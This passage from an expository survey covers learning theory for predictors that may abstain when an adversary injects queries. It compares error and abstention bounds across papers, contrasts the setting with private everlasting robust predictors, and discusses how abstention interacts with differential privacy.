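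Inference dimension is infinite for halfspaces in three or more dimensions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave a method for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary is oblivious, meaning it fixes its injections in advance. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a vast number of candidate predictors. Each candidate treats a particular set of rounds as legitimate and uses the queries from those rounds to estimate the probabilities $\rho_k$. One of these assumptions is correct, but which one is unknown. AbstainBoost predicts the majority label when enough candidates give a label, and otherwise abstains.

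Over $T$ queries, with a class of VC dimension $d$, AbstainBoost makes on the order of $T^{3a}$ wrong answers and $d^2T^{1-a}$ wrong abstentions for any $a$ up to 1/3, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $a=1/4$, the total error is on the order of $d^2T^{3/4}$. This is less than $T$ only if $T$ exceeds $d^8$, which is a hundred million when $d=10$.

Blanchard and colleagues then reduced the total to order $\sqrt{dT}$ without running any candidates. Their predictor looks for sets $U$ of past queries whose labels could change in every possible way without contradicting the labels of the other queries. It gives each such set weight $\beta^{|U|}$ and tracks the sum of the weights. For thresholds, the sets are the empty set, the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill reading, so the sum is $1+2\beta$. The predictor abstains when the sum would stay above three quarters of its current value whichever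 label the new query has.

Each query can raise the sum by a factor of at most $1+\beta$, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. Since the sum never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most about $3.5\beta T$. In any history, only about $2d/\beta$ queries would cause an abstention if they came last, so the $n$-th legitimate query causes one with probability at most about $2d/(\beta n)$. Giving older queries more weight removes a factor of $\log T$ from the bound on total abstentions. Setting $\beta=\sqrt{d/T}$ best balances mistakes against abstentions.

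They use a sum of weights instead of the fraction of past queries whose labels are still free. An adversary could push that fraction towards zero by repeating a single query, but the sum does not shrink in this way.

Blanchard and colleagues also proved that for some classes no predictor can improve on $\sqrt{dT}$ by more than a constant factor. For VC dimension 10 and a million queries, their bound for unknown $D$ is about 21,500 wrong answers, compared with 480 when $D$ is known.

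### What adaptive adversaries change

The argument about random order fails if $D$ is unknown and the adversary adapts. It requires the injected queries to stay the same when the legitimate queries are reordered, but an adaptive adversary would respond to the new order by injecting different queries.

Yu and Blanchard avoided this problem for classes of finite reduction dimension. Given $n$ points and a limit $\ell$, imposing at most $\ell$ labels on the original class produces a smaller class. The reduction dimension is finite if the number of these smaller classes that differ on the $n$ points grows only as a power of $n$. Estimates from legitimate queries can then be accurate for all of the smaller classes at once, including whichever one the adversary steers the predictor towards. Halfspaces in any number of dimensions have finite reduction dimension, which answered a question Edelman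 and Goel had left open.

| Result | Distribution | Adversary | Classes | Wrong answers | Abstentions on legitimate queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | Adaptive | All of VC dimension $d$ | $d^2\log T$ | $6d$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | Adaptive | All of VC dimension $d$ | $d\log T$ | 2 |
| Goel and colleagues | Unknown | Adaptive | VC dimension 1 | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
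| Edelman and Goel | Unknown | Adaptive | Halfspaces in the plane | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Oblivious | All of VC dimension $d$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $d^2T^{3/4}$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Oblivious | All of VC dimension $d$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Adaptive | Halfspaces in $p$ dimensions | $\sqrt T+p^5$ | $p^5\sqrt T$ |

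The table omits constants and, for unknown distributions, logarithmic factors. The logarithmic factors matter in the last row, where the published bound includes the fifth power of the logarithm. For halfspaces in the plane, that bound is smaller than $T$ only beyond $10^{19}$ queries.

A predictor that may decline to answer can handle adaptive adversaries if the distribution is known. If it is unknown, how the number of errors grows with $T$ is settled, up to logarithmic factors, for classes of finite reduction dimension. Nobody knows whether every class of finite VC dimension has a predictor whose errors become a negligible share of the queries.

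### How the assumptions compare with those of PERP

A private everlasting robust predictor (PERP) faces a similar mixture of queries, but under very different rules:

| | Predictor that may abstain | PERP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | After every query | Only in the initial training set |
| Declining to answer | Allowed, and free on hostile queries | Not allowed |
| Hostile queries | Any number, at any time | Each query with probability $1-\gamma$ |
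| Wrong answers to hostile queries | Count as errors | Do not count |
| Length of the stream | $T$ queries | Unlimited |
| Guarantee | Few errors in total | Error rate of at most $\alpha$ at all times |
| Privacy | None | For the training set and every query |

Correct labels let an abstaining predictor withstand a flood of hostile queries, because it keeps learning true facts even from an attacker. PERP, by contrast, has to label its own new training data, and a long run without legitimate queries can ruin it. All the papers in the first table assume that the labels an abstaining predictor receives are correct. Carolin Heinzler's *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to noisy labels for thresholds.

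In practice, a hospital may learn the correct label only for some queries. Yu and Blanchard, and later Blanchard and colleagues, studied predictors that see the label only after giving an answer, and obtained nearly the same bounds. A hospital might well face the opposite situation, in which an abstention leads to a laboratory test but nobody checks the answers. The cautious predictor for thresholds would still work, because it abstains whenever it could learn something new from the label. The other algorithms learn from their mistakes, so they need someone to check their answers.

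When $D$ is unknown, allowing any number of injections also weakens the guarantee, because the $T$ in the bound $\sqrt{dT}$ counts all queries, including the attacker's. Suppose that 10,000 patients use a predictor for a class of VC dimension 10. If an attacker sends about a thousand times as many queries as the patients, bringing the total to ten million, $\sqrt{dT}$ is 10,000, and the guarantee would allow the predictor to turn every patient away, even ignoring constant factors. If the predictor knows $D$, it still abstains on only two legitimate queries on average.

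### Abstention and privacy

Neither Goel and colleagues nor the three 2026 papers consider privacy, and their algorithms would need substantial changes to become private. For example, the cautious predictor for thresholds abstains exactly between two patients' readings, so anyone could find both readings by bisection.

If GenericBBL abstained on contested queries, each abstention would use as much privacy budget as a contested answer does now, but abstaining could prevent some wrong answers. The same seems to hold for Stemmer's predictor for rectangles, which now answers 0 whenever a test gives a "medium" result.

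*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser and Thudi, 2023) tested classifiers that abstain when unsure and are trained with differential privacy, in a setting without injected queries. Several popular ways of deciding when to abstain worked badly because they increased the risk of privacy leakage. The most suitable method used only intermediate versions of the model saved during private training, so it needed no further access to the data. Privacy also made the classifiers worse at choosing when to abstain. To match the accuracy of non-private models on the queries they answered, they had to decline considerably more queries as the privacy budget shrank.
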